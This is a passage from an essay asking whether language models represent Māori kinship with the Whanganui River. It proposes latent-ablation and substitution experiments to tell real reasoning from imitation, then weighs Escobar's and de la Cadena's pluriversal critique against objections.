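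The second answer could still be an imitation, put together from court documents and newspaper articles. To find out, researchers could use cases where concern for kin and concern for nature lead to different advice. For example, a scheme might clean the water but cut the river off from a tributary, or bar families from visiting it. Researchers could also invent a people who are related to a glacier, so the model has no ready-made text to repeat, and see whether it draws suitable conclusions about visiting, naming or selling it. People from Whanganui would have to judge the answers about their river, and they might well disagree.

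Latents could supply separate evidence. In an open model, researchers could find a direction for family obligation, using only texts about human families, and another for Māori culture, using texts that don't mention kinship. They would remove each in turn while the model answered questions about the river. If $p$ is the share of answers that base their advice on obligations to the river, the two effects are

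$$\Delta_{\text{kin}} = p - p_{\text{without kin}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{culture}} = p - p_{\text{without culture}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 80 percent. If removing the direction for family obligation lowers it to 20 percent, while removing the one for Māori culture lowers it only to 70 percent, the model seems to be reasoning from kinship. If the figures are reversed, it is more likely repeating what texts about Māori tend to contain. Removing a random direction would show how much the answers change from interference alone.

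Researchers could also replace the concept of family obligation with that of a tenant's obligation to a landlord. If the advice depends on the relationship, it should shift to contracts and notice periods, much as Claude's answer changed from 8 legs to 6 when researchers replaced "spider" with "ant".

A positive result would show that the model uses kinship to reach its conclusions. It wouldn't show that the model regards the river as an ancestor, but the model can give a useful answer without doing so. A lawyer from Wellington with no ties to the river can reason correctly from other people's kinship with it.

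### Worlds made in practice

Some scholars would say that all this misses the point, because a world consists of practices and relations as well as words. The anthropologist Arturo Escobar, in a passage that Morris quotes in a review of his book, rejects the idea of a "One-World World", the assumption that different cultures have different views of one underlying nature. Escobar thinks this assumption lets the West treat its own account as reality and everyone else's as belief. He instead proposes a pluriverse, "a world where many worlds fit", a phrase from the Zapatista movement in Mexico. In his summary of the book, Rorotoko's *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018), he traces the idea partly to Indigenous, peasant and Afro-descendant groups in Latin America who are defending their land against mining and similar projects.

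Marisol de la Cadena argues that for the Quechua speakers she worked with near Cuzco, Ausangate is a being that people must treat with respect and also the mountain that geologists describe. Mario Blaser argues similarly that different practices bring about the caribou that Canadian wildlife managers count and the *atîku* that Innu hunters deal with, so the two are not simply one animal under two descriptions. The philosopher Annemarie Mol, quoted in *Ontologies in Design* (2025), describes this move as multiplying reality instead of "the eyes of the beholder".

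On this view, the number of dimensions in a latent doesn't matter. The river is kin because people visit it, speak to it, look after it and answer for it, and a model does none of these things. Hoping that one shared space could hold every way of dividing up the world repeats the mistake, because it fits each world into somebody else's scheme. Offering people more options would not help either, since Escobar wants to "transform the kinds of beings we desire to be" (quoted in Anthrodendum's *Designs for the Pluriverse*, 2018).

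The most serious objection is that people from supposedly different worlds can disagree with each other. The Whanganui tribes and the government argued about the same river for generations and eventually reached a settlement, which would be hard to explain if they had been talking about different things. Pluriversal thinkers can answer that worlds overlap, and that Ausangate is both a mountain and a being. But the more the worlds overlap, the harder it is to distinguish this view from the ordinary one that people share a world and live in it differently.

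Another objection is that a dangerous bacterium in the water would make people ill whatever their relation to the river, and an assistant should say so in every language. There is also a risk of treating "the Māori world" as a single view that every Māori person shares.

Pluriversal thought is more convincing as a warning about power than as a theory of how many worlds there are. The law on the Whanganui River shows why the warning matters. It expresses kinship through the legal category of a person, and *Fluid personality* criticises it for still excluding Māori ownership of fresh water. But the law also gives people a role that no description of the river could, because the tribes and the government jointly appoint two people to act as the river's human face, according to Te Tari Whakatau's *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*.
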